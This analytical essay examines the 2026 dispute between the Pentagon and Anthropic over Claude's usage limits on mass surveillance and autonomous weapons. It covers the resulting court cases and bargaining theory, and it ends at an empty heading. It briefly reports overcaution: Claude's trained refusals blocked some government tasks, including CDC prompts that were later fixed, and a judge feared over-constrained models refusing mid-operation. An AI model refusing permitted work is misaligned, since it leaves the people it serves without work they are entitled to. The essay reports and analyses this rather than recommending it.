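# Late Legal Remedies and the Credibility of Corporate AI Safety Commitments

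## What happened when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on Claude?

A corporate AI safety commitment is a company's public or contractual promise to limit how it builds its AI, or what customers may do with it, at some disadvantage to itself. The promise is credible if other people have good reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. Governments can penalize a company for keeping its promise, and an official can announce the penalty in an afternoon. A court may then need weeks to suspend the penalty and months or years to decide whether the official had the power to impose it. A company knows about these delays when it chooses between its promise and its business.

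In 2026 the Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, demanded that the American AI developer Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon the President ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The first court order in Anthropic's favour took effect 34 days after the President's order, and the litigation was still running in late November.

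### Two lines in a contract

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text. It can answer questions, write software and, with access to other tools, carry out tasks by itself. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has had its own version, Claude Gov, which can analyse Top Secret documents and has fewer restrictions than the commercial product, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

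Anthropic trains Claude towards certain values and away from certain tasks, and on the commercial version it runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in. It also has a usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a model. The two limits were in this policy, and they barred customers in the Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's September opinion, gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude would independently identify a military target, judge that the conditions for attacking it hold, and launch the strike. By January 2026 the Department's version of the policy did allow offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection.

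Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit" and notes that Anthropic could not directly see what the Department did with the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read them, and the monitoring could not interrupt anything. The safety commitment depended only on the Department's agreement to the terms and Anthropic's unwillingness to sell without them.

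Other restraints are built into Claude itself, and the D.C. Circuit considered them important. For example, Anthropic has trained the model not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The government's briefs repeatedly cited one such episode from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this. The California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the fix.

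Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasons for the two limits in emails to the Department. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that its mistakes would be grave. Much of this is a supplier's claim about its product, and a better model could eventually make it obsolete. But Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would erode the purpose for which its founders started the company, a reason that would still apply however much the model improved.

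The Department had accepted both limits when it took on Claude. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In June 2025, it and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, granted Claude high-level cloud security authorisations. In July 2025, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Another agreement in August offered Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

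### The demand and the deadline

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, only the law limits how the customer may use the product. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in these talks but kept the two limits.

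On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the Department's negotiating position a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would then have required an exception to his order. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, still kept emailing and exchanging draft contract language. Amodei said more than once that if Anthropic was the wrong supplier for the Department, he would help it move Claude out of its systems.

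Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for hard lines against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". The press also reported on the talks using unnamed sources, and both men complained in their emails about the publicity.

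Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting, and the government has not disputed her account of it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other suppliers had never raised them. He did not say that the model was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. He added that the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats rest on opposite findings, since the first implies that Anthropic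 is a danger to military systems and the second that it is indispensable to them.

A customer who threatens to buy elsewhere unless a term is dropped is bargaining, and everyone in the litigation, including Anthropic, accepts that the Department could have stopped using Claude and found another supplier. Coercion is a threat to leave someone worse off than they are entitled to be unless they comply. Hegseth plainly threatened to do more than take the Department's business elsewhere. Whether that was coercion depends on what Anthropic was entitled to, and in particular on whether the law protected it from the designation. The two courts that have ruled disagree on whether it did.

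Amodei answered in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he added that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted.

### The afternoon of 27 February

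President Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline if that deadline was in Washington time. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, nobody who does business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, though Anthropic would continue serving the Department for up to six months. Hegseth wrote, "This decision is final," and neither he nor Trump cited a statute.

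Read literally, the second post was very broad. For example, the California court said, a firm that runs its customer service chatbot on Claude could no longer be a defence contractor.

Agencies began cutting off Anthropic that same Friday, without waiting for paperwork. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Officials at the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "[p]er POTUS". On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Treasury followed on Monday. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break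 with Anthropic.

At a hearing on 24 March, twenty-five days after Hegseth announced the ban on contractors in a post, the judge asked the government's lawyer what law had allowed Hegseth to issue it. The lawyer knew of none, and he agreed that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Asked why Hegseth had made it, he answered, "I don't know." The Department still would not agree to a court order against the ban. Before the hearing, businesses had been deciding whether to keep Anthropic as a supplier based on the post. Trade associations told the court that their members could not tell whether the Department would reject products that already contained code written by Claude.

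### Two letters, two statutes, two courts

The Pentagon announced its decision before formally making it. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets the government exclude that supplier from contracts. No administration had applied one to an American company before. Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining the reasons on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed on 3 March, and on 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law.

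One letter relied on section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), which grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Only the Department can use it, and it covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence work, command and control, or weapons. It addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress, but he need not warn the supplier. Section 3252 does not empower him to shut a company out of other agencies, or to make contractors drop it for work unrelated to those systems.

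The other letter relied on section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head covered by that Act can use it, and its wording is broader because it addresses the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate information technology that the government buys. It allows an agency to refuse contracts with a supplier and to bar its contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. But the agency head must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding. Hegseth used an exception that allows the agency head to act first and hear the supplier "as soon as practicable" afterwards if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

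Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, on the day Anthropic filed, that a company contesting an exclusion under section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice. Congress barred every other court from hearing such a case. Section 3252 has no comparable rule, so Anthropic took that designation, together with the President's order and Hegseth's post, to the federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March. Because the Department had invoked both laws, no single court could lift the whole penalty.

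Anthropic went to court without having seen the Department's full reasons. The letters of 4 March did not give the factual basis for the designations. The company received Michael's memorandum with the government's opposition brief, which was due on 17 March. Anthropic (2026) stated in its D.C. Circuit brief that it did not receive the formal determination under section 4713 until 19 March, twenty days after the posts.

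The memorandum has attracted less attention than an email Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth finalised the designation. Michael wrote of the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". The government argued that continuing to negotiate showed it had not been punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The judge in California concluded instead that the stated danger was a pretext. The danger may have lain in the contract terms, in which case signing a new contract would have removed it, but the government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract provided. If that was the fear, no contract could have resolved it. The email is easiest to explain if officials were still using the designation as leverage.

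### The calendar

A court can help a penalised company at two stages. The first is interim relief, an order that suspends a measure until the court decides the case. Anthropic sought this in both courts, through a preliminary injunction in San Francisco and a stay in Washington. The second is final judgment, when the court decides the case and only an appeal or a rehearing remains. The dates below count from 27 February as day 0.

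| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −3 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | −1 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | 0 | The President and Hegseth post their orders; agencies start cutting off Claude |
| 3 March | 4 | Hegseth signs the designations under sections 3252 and 4713 |
| 4 March | 5 | Anthropic receives both letters; Michael writes that the parties are "very close" |
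| 9 March | 10 | Anthropic files suit in San Francisco and a petition in the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | 27 | The San Francisco court grants a preliminary injunction |
| 2 April | 34 | The injunction takes effect; the government appeals |
| 8 April | 40 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to stay the section 4713 designation |
| 19 May | 81 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument |
| 30 July | 153 | The San Francisco court hears argument on final judgment |
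| 27 August | 181 | Final judgment for Anthropic on the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | 210 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | 228 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 20 November | 266 | The request is still undecided |

The March injunction covered the President's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, because the judge thought Anthropic likely to win and likely to suffer lasting harm in the meantime. Lin (2026), the judge in San Francisco, wrote in the order that it restored the situation as of 27 February and did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers. She delayed its effect for seven days, which is why the table includes both day 27 and day 34. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and the parties later agreed to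 pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Six days after the injunction took effect, three judges in Washington declined to block the designation under section 4713 because they found that the balance of interests favoured the government during an active military conflict. By the second week of April, Anthropic had interim relief from one designation but not the other. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the remaining designation kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Civilian agencies could use the models again.

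By then, parts of the government were moving closer to the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity, and on 17 April Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. Around that time, the press reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, itself part of the Department, were beginning to deploy Mythos.

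The D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite the case, and it moved quickly for an appeals court, hearing argument less than six weeks after refusing the stay. According to the docket in the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges then asked for further briefs, and on 4 June (day 97) Anthropic told them that it had received the Department's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. That decision ended the after-the-fact hearing that section 4713 provides for. Anthropic filed a second petition, the court joined it to the first on 24 June, and another round of briefs ran into August.

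The San Francisco court finished earlier. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling on the written evidence without a trial, and the court held a hearing in July. On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and had acted outside section 3252. The ruling came exactly six months after the original posts, which was the length of the phase-out period the President and Hegseth had announced.

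The Department kept moving its work off Anthropic in the meantime, which the injunction allowed. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had fast-tracked the migration and were close to completing it for classified work. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, finding that the Secretary had acted within his powers under section 4713 and the Constitution. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

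That left two rulings, a month apart, on two designations that arrived in the same post. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argued that the September ruling puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, a bipartisan group of seventeen former officials backed the petition with a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case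 because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Nine months after the posts, nobody knew whether the section 4713 designation would stand.

### A limit on a product, or a veto over the military

Anthropic says it was honest about what its product could not do when it sold it, explained its reasons to the Pentagon, and offered to leave on good terms. It also says it had no wish to direct military operations. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, swore to this in a declaration, and the company had proposed contract language that expressly disclaimed any authority to do so.

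The government says that a private company tried to place itself in the chain of command. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of wanting "to seize veto power" over operational decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, made the same argument in an April post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, saying that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department. Michael called the March injunction "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Thayer (2026) makes the government's case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business,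 but objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

The facts partly support each side. Michael's best evidence concerns a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to either limit. A term that the supplier can waive by telephone during an operation looks more like a veto than a fixed contract term does, even if Anthropic meant the offer as flexibility. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a live military operation. That evidence is weaker because he did not name the executive, the remark went to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Department before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to the use. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless accepted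 that the episode had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The government had to narrow its claims about the technology. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the model is running on the Department's systems, and that the Department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk in future updates. Anthropic's evidence did not resolve a different worry, which Judge Katsas emphasized in September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.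 A model's training could make it refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening, but deleting the two limits from the usage policy would not change that training.

The courts disagree even on why the government penalised Anthropic. The California court found that the government acted because Anthropic took the dispute to the public, and that a quiet refusal would not have led to the same measures. The judges in Washington attributed the designation to the refusal itself, which their April order calls the "impetus", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). For a company with a safety commitment, this difference matters less than it seems. Even if the company is penalised only for defending its promise publicly, and not for keeping it, outsiders can hardly rely on a promise that it dares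 to keep only in private.

Suppose another AI developer has made a similar promise, and an official gives it three days to drop that promise. The developer must either drop the promise or accept the penalty. It has seen that Anthropic's penalty was imposed in an afternoon, that partial relief followed in the fifth week, and that two courts reached opposite answers after Anthropic's largest military customer had begun to leave. What can the developer learn from this order of events about whether to keep its promise?

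## How does delay change a company's choice between holding out and giving way?

If the developer holds out, it bears the penalty until a court steps in, and possibly for good. If it gives way, it avoids the penalty but loses whatever the promise was worth to it. A slower court increases the loss from holding out without changing the loss from giving way, so delay often makes more developers give way. But a developer that could count on getting its money back with interest, and could survive the wait, would have no reason to mind waiting two years more than waiting one month.

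### Threats and promises that people believe

The usual account of credibility comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Now suppose he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with somebody else that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying more would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer's commitment is credible because he has changed his own incentives and the seller can see this.

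Some threats need no such device. A shop that threatens to match a rival's price cut would do so anyway. Other threats would hurt whoever carries them out, like a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. This threat is credible if the employer has good reason to expect the union to strike even after the threat has failed. Schelling suggests several ways to create that expectation, such as staking one's reputation on carrying out the threat.

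*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds that no outside body can impose consequences on a leading AI developer whose safety performance is unsatisfactory. The company also wrote its own usage policy and can rewrite it. That leaves only its reputation to pledge, which Schelling thought was sometimes all a negotiator had. Such a pledge works only if other people can see both the promise and whether the company kept it.

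By late February, Anthropic had a lot to lose by giving way. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, written before the deadline, the AI blogger thezvi (2026) argued that the company could not fold because it had recruited its staff and won many of its business customers as the responsible AI developer. He compared it to a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown the steering wheel out of the window. But Hegseth had also committed himself by setting a general rule on "any lawful use" and a public deadline. Schelling warned that two sides who commit themselves to incompatible positions can fail to reach a deal even if both would have preferred one.

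### Refusing to buy, and going further

Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that usage restrictions are extremely common in technology contracts and that a buyer who dislikes them can find another seller. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) adds that the Pentagon could have reopened the contract to competition. The threatened designation went further because it would also affect Anthropic's business with others.

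Philosophers have found it hard to say how a threat like this differs from hard bargaining. The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick thought that one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes an action less attractive than refraining from it, if the other person then refrains partly to avoid that consequence. But ordinary offers have the same structure. A travel agent will give you a holiday only if you pay, just as a robber will leave you unharmed only if you pay. To tell them apart, we need a baseline, the situation you would have been in without the proposal. If you refuse to pay, the robber proposes to leave you worse off than that baseline, while the travel agent doesn't.

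Nozick also saw that there can be two baselines. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. If officials punished suppliers often enough, sparing one that complied would look like a favour by the statistical baseline. The definition of coercion used here avoids this problem because its baseline is what the company was entitled to beforehand.

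That is close to the first half of a test proposed by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. He held that a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to leave them worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to comply. The second half is less useful here, because a company still has to work out whether it has a reasonable alternative. Nozick thought that coercion must succeed, so by his standard nobody coerced Anthropic, which refused. Kiener reports that many theorists drop this requirement when judging the person who makes the threat, and it makes sense to drop it when judging an official.

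If the California court is right, Hegseth's threat was coercion when measured against what the company was entitled to. In the D.C. Circuit, the answer depended on intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that Anthropic had argued that a supply chain risk requires some ill intent. The majority disagreed and read "manipulate" to cover any skilful control of a product, whatever the motive. On this reading, Anthropic had no legal protection from the designation under section 4713, although it might still have a moral complaint. Kiener mentions blackmail, in which someone threatens an act that is legitimate by itself, such as reporting a crime, to extract something that should have no connection with that act. But if the contract terms were the security problem, as the government says, then the designation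 and the demand were connected, and the comparison with blackmail is weak.

The distinction also matters for how a company enforces its terms. After OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, it said that it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, by Duffy, argues that OpenAI can make the government comply only by leaving, and that Anthropic had assumed it was free to leave too. An ordinary customer can cost a company sales over its terms, but a government that penalises the company for leaving makes the terms themselves harder to enforce.

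### A small model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of them estimates Anthropic's losses. A company must choose once between holding out and giving way. It knows these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | What the penalty costs the company each month, from the first day | $10 million |
| T | Months until a court lifts the penalty, if it ever does | 1, 6 or 24 |
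| p | The probability that a court lifts it | 0.8 |
| r | The share of the interim loss that the company gets back, with interest, if it wins | 0 to 1 |
| K | Losses that no ruling restores | 0 |
| ρ | The monthly discount rate: how much less the company values money for each month it has to wait | 0.02 |
| V | What keeping the commitment is worth to the company | $130 million |

c excludes the customer's own contract, because the customer was free to end it. V is the commitment's value minus the profit from that contract. It includes anything the company would lose by breaking its promise, such as staff or customers, plus whatever its leaders would sacrifice for the principle. A discount rate of 2% a month, or about 27% a year, is high, but may well be realistic for a fast-growing company that is short of capital.

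If no court ever lifts the penalty, the company loses c every month forever. With discounting, that is worth c/ρ today, or $500 million. If a court lifts the penalty after T months, the company loses only the first part of this, (c/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρT)). For six months this is about $57 million, slightly less than the $60 million the company actually pays, because the later payments count for less. To get the expected cost of holding out, C, we weigh the two outcomes by their probabilities, subtract the expected repayment and add K:

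C = K + (c/ρ)[1 − p·e^(−ρT) − p·r·(1 − e^(−ρT))]

The company holds out if V is greater than C. It is easier to see what delay does if we rearrange the same formula:

C = K + (1 − p)(c/ρ) + p(1 − r)(c/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρT))

After K comes the risk of losing the case altogether, which is $100 million in the example. The last term is what the company loses while waiting for a case it goes on to win, minus whatever it gets back. T appears only there. This gives the following costs of holding out, in millions of dollars:

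| Months until relief | Nothing repaid (r = 0) | Half repaid (r = 0.5) | Everything repaid (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 104 | 100 |
| 6 | 145 | 123 | 100 |
| 24 | 252 | 176 | 100 |

Suppose V is $130 million. If the company recovers none of its losses, it holds out when relief takes one month, gives way when relief takes six months, and is indifferent at just under four months. If it recovers half its losses, it can hold out for six months but not for two years. If it recovers all of them, it holds out however long the court takes.

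### When does the wait matter?

Delay therefore makes the company give way only when the company cannot recover what it loses in the meantime. In the United States, sovereign immunity blocks most claims for money against the government, so r is usually close to zero and the left-hand column of figures is the most realistic.

Full repayment is also hard to achieve because it must include interest. Suppose the government returns every dollar after two years but pays no interest. The company gets back $240 million, which is worth only about $149 million to it on the day the penalty starts. Its interim loss is worth about $191 million on that day, so r is 0.78. The cost of holding out rises to $134 million, and the company gives way.

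A fixed permanent loss K, such as a contract lost on the first afternoon, raises the cost of holding out by the same amount whether the court is fast or slow. Delay matters if K grows during the wait. For example, customers may switch to another supplier, rebuild their software around it and never return. If this costs the company $6 million for every month until the ruling, a six-month wait brings the cost of holding out to $136 million even if everything else is repaid in full, so the company again gives way.

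The formula leaves out the company's need to pay its bills while it waits. If the company has $50 million to spare and the penalty costs $10 million a month, it runs out of money after five months and has to give way, even if it is certain to win and be repaid in month six. In principle it could borrow against the repayment, but a lender would have to believe that the company would win and be repaid, and where r is near zero there is almost no repayment to borrow against.

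Investors may also lose confidence when a company most needs their money. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted by thezvi, warned before the designation that it would make investors doubt whether Anthropic's next round of growth was worth funding, when capital was already a major constraint. Anthropic was still in a far better position than most companies would have been. Understanding AI, a newsletter, cited projected 2026 revenue of $18 billion and concluded that Anthropic could easily give up a $200 million contract. It said the Pentagon's leverage came from the designation, which could make other companies choose between Anthropic and federal business. A small developer with the same promise and an equally good legal case might not hold out until the first hearing.

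### Why would an official make a threat he expects to lose in court?

The analysis so far has taken the threat as given, but an official has to decide whether to make it, and his gains and losses differ from the company's. Suppose he gains G if the company gives way, and personally loses L if it refuses and he has to carry out the threat. If q is the chance that the company gives way, the threat is worth making when qG is greater than (1 − q)L.

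The chance of winning in court matters to the official only as far as a defeat would raise L. A defeat may not raise L much, because government lawyers defend the case, public funds cover the costs, and a final ruling may come after he has moved to another job. Schelling wrote that one way to make a threat believable is to hand it to an agent who gains from carrying it out but is "relieved of any responsibility for the further costs". He meant hired negotiators, but many officials are in a similar position without anyone having planned it.

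Even a small chance of success can then justify the threat. Just before the deadline, thezvi cited prediction markets that gave a 14% chance that Anthropic would comply. At those odds, the threat is worth making if the official would gain a little over six times as much from a concession as they would personally lose from failure. The official may also gain something if the company refuses. The press reported that the Pentagon hoped its talks with Anthropic would push OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept all lawful uses too. If so, penalising Anthropic could warn the others, which would give officials a reason to carry out the threat even after Anthropic had refused. One senior Pentagon official told Axios that they would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this."

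Delay makes a threat more attractive to an official in two ways. It makes holding out harder, so more companies give way, and it postpones any embarrassment in court. This is the clearest way in which slow courts could lead officials to make more threats, as well as making those threats more likely to succeed.

The penalty can, however, cause serious problems for the government. The same Pentagon official said that removing Claude would be an enormous pain, and Understanding AI argued that some technology firms might drop the Pentagon as a customer to keep using Anthropic's models. Whether this deters an official depends on how many of these problems he has to deal with himself. The calculation also does not show that Hegseth or Michael acted cynically. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national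 security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An official who sincerely believes this will see removing a dangerous supplier as a gain, whatever the company does.

Schelling also noticed that extortion often has to be attached to an ordinary negotiation. If two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, one of them can threaten to raise some other tariff purely as punishment, but not if the negotiators have no authority to discuss other tariffs. At the Pentagon, nothing kept the contract and the designation apart, and Michael both negotiated the contract with Amodei and wrote the memorandum that justified the designation.

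### How many companies would keep the promise?

Someone who relies on a safety commitment cannot see V, so before the threat arrives they can only estimate how likely V is to exceed C, perhaps partly from the company's past conduct. If many companies make the same promise, its credibility is the share of them whose V exceeds C.

Suppose these companies' values of V are spread evenly between zero and $300 million. With no repayment, 64% of them hold out if relief takes a month, 52% if it takes six months, and 16% if it takes two years. With full repayment, 67% hold out in all three cases. Without repayment, then, a slow court makes the companies' promises less believable even though the companies are just as sincere.

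The result in this example depends heavily on V being evenly spread. Delay changes the decision only for companies whose V lies between the cost of a short wait and the cost of a long one. If most safety commitments were instead either marketing that a company would drop over $10 million or convictions that it would defend at a cost of $1 billion, hardly any companies would fall in that range, and faster courts would make almost no difference to which ones keep their word. Nobody has measured how V is distributed among AI developers.

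V is hard to measure even for one company after the fact. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls Anthropic's refusal the most consequential decision the organisation has made, but finds it unclear whether the motive was institutional commitment, commercial positioning or an attempt to reach a compromise with the government. The motive matters little for predicting that a company will hold out, since all three add to V. It matters more for predicting what the company will do next time, because a commercial motive may disappear when the market changes.

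### Waiting in other theories of bargaining

The best-known economic model of impatience in negotiations, from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), has two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which each values less the longer they wait. If waiting one round leaves a payment worth a fraction δ₁ of its original value to the party that proposes first and δ₂ to the other, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the pie. If the parties are a government and a company and both fractions are 0.98, the split is almost even, but raising only the government's fraction to 0.995 gives it about 80%, whichever proposes first.

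In Rubinstein's model, the parties agree at once, but what each would lose by waiting still determines what each gets. Similarly, a company that gives way on the day of the threat is responding to the delay it would have faced, though it never files a lawsuit and may never tell anyone. Court records therefore contain mainly the companies that held out, so counting lawsuits would overstate how often companies hold out.

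But Anthropic and the Pentagon did not agree at once. One reason may be that a limit on mass surveillance is harder to divide than a pie. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* offers another possible reason. It extends Rubinstein's approach to negotiations where each side's payoff during the disagreement depends on what both sides do, such as when a designation takes effect while the parties are still exchanging drafts. In this version, rational parties who know everything about each other can still delay agreement. The theory also allows many outcomes when the parties are patient enough, so it is compatible with what happened in 2026 but doesn't really explain it.

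Other research looks at what happens before any dispute. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a telephone network that costs $10 million a year to run, because the government has promised to allow charges that bring in $25 million a year. Once the network is built, the government cuts the charges to bring in only $11 million a year. The company keeps operating because it still covers its running costs, but it will never recover its investment. Economists call this hold-up, and a company that expects it won't build the network.

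In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) looked for this problem in telecommunications in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that very different regulatory procedures could work well as long as something restrained arbitrary administrative action. Without it, long-term investment did not occur. Some countries could achieve that restraint only with inflexible rules. This is a drawback because a government that cannot act arbitrarily may also be slow to act when it has good reason.

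Anthropic had made investments of this kind. Claude Gov and eighteen months of security vetting are worth little to a company that the government has shut out. But unlike a telephone company, Anthropic could sell most of what it had built to other customers, so hold-up should matter less here. Companies are more likely to respond by avoiding government work, or by taking it without asking for limits. CCIA and the Oxford comment both predict that the designation will discourage technology companies from working with the military. The early evidence is mixed at best, since OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours.

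The government has a commitment problem of its own. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how a government may no longer want to carry out the policy it wanted people to expect once they have relied on it. The Pentagon would like suppliers to believe that they can negotiate terms safely, but in a particular dispute it may still prefer to use every power it has. Duffy concludes that an AI safety commitment in a military contract is only as trustworthy as the government's own commitment to respect the contract and the supplier's rights.

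### Where the model could mislead

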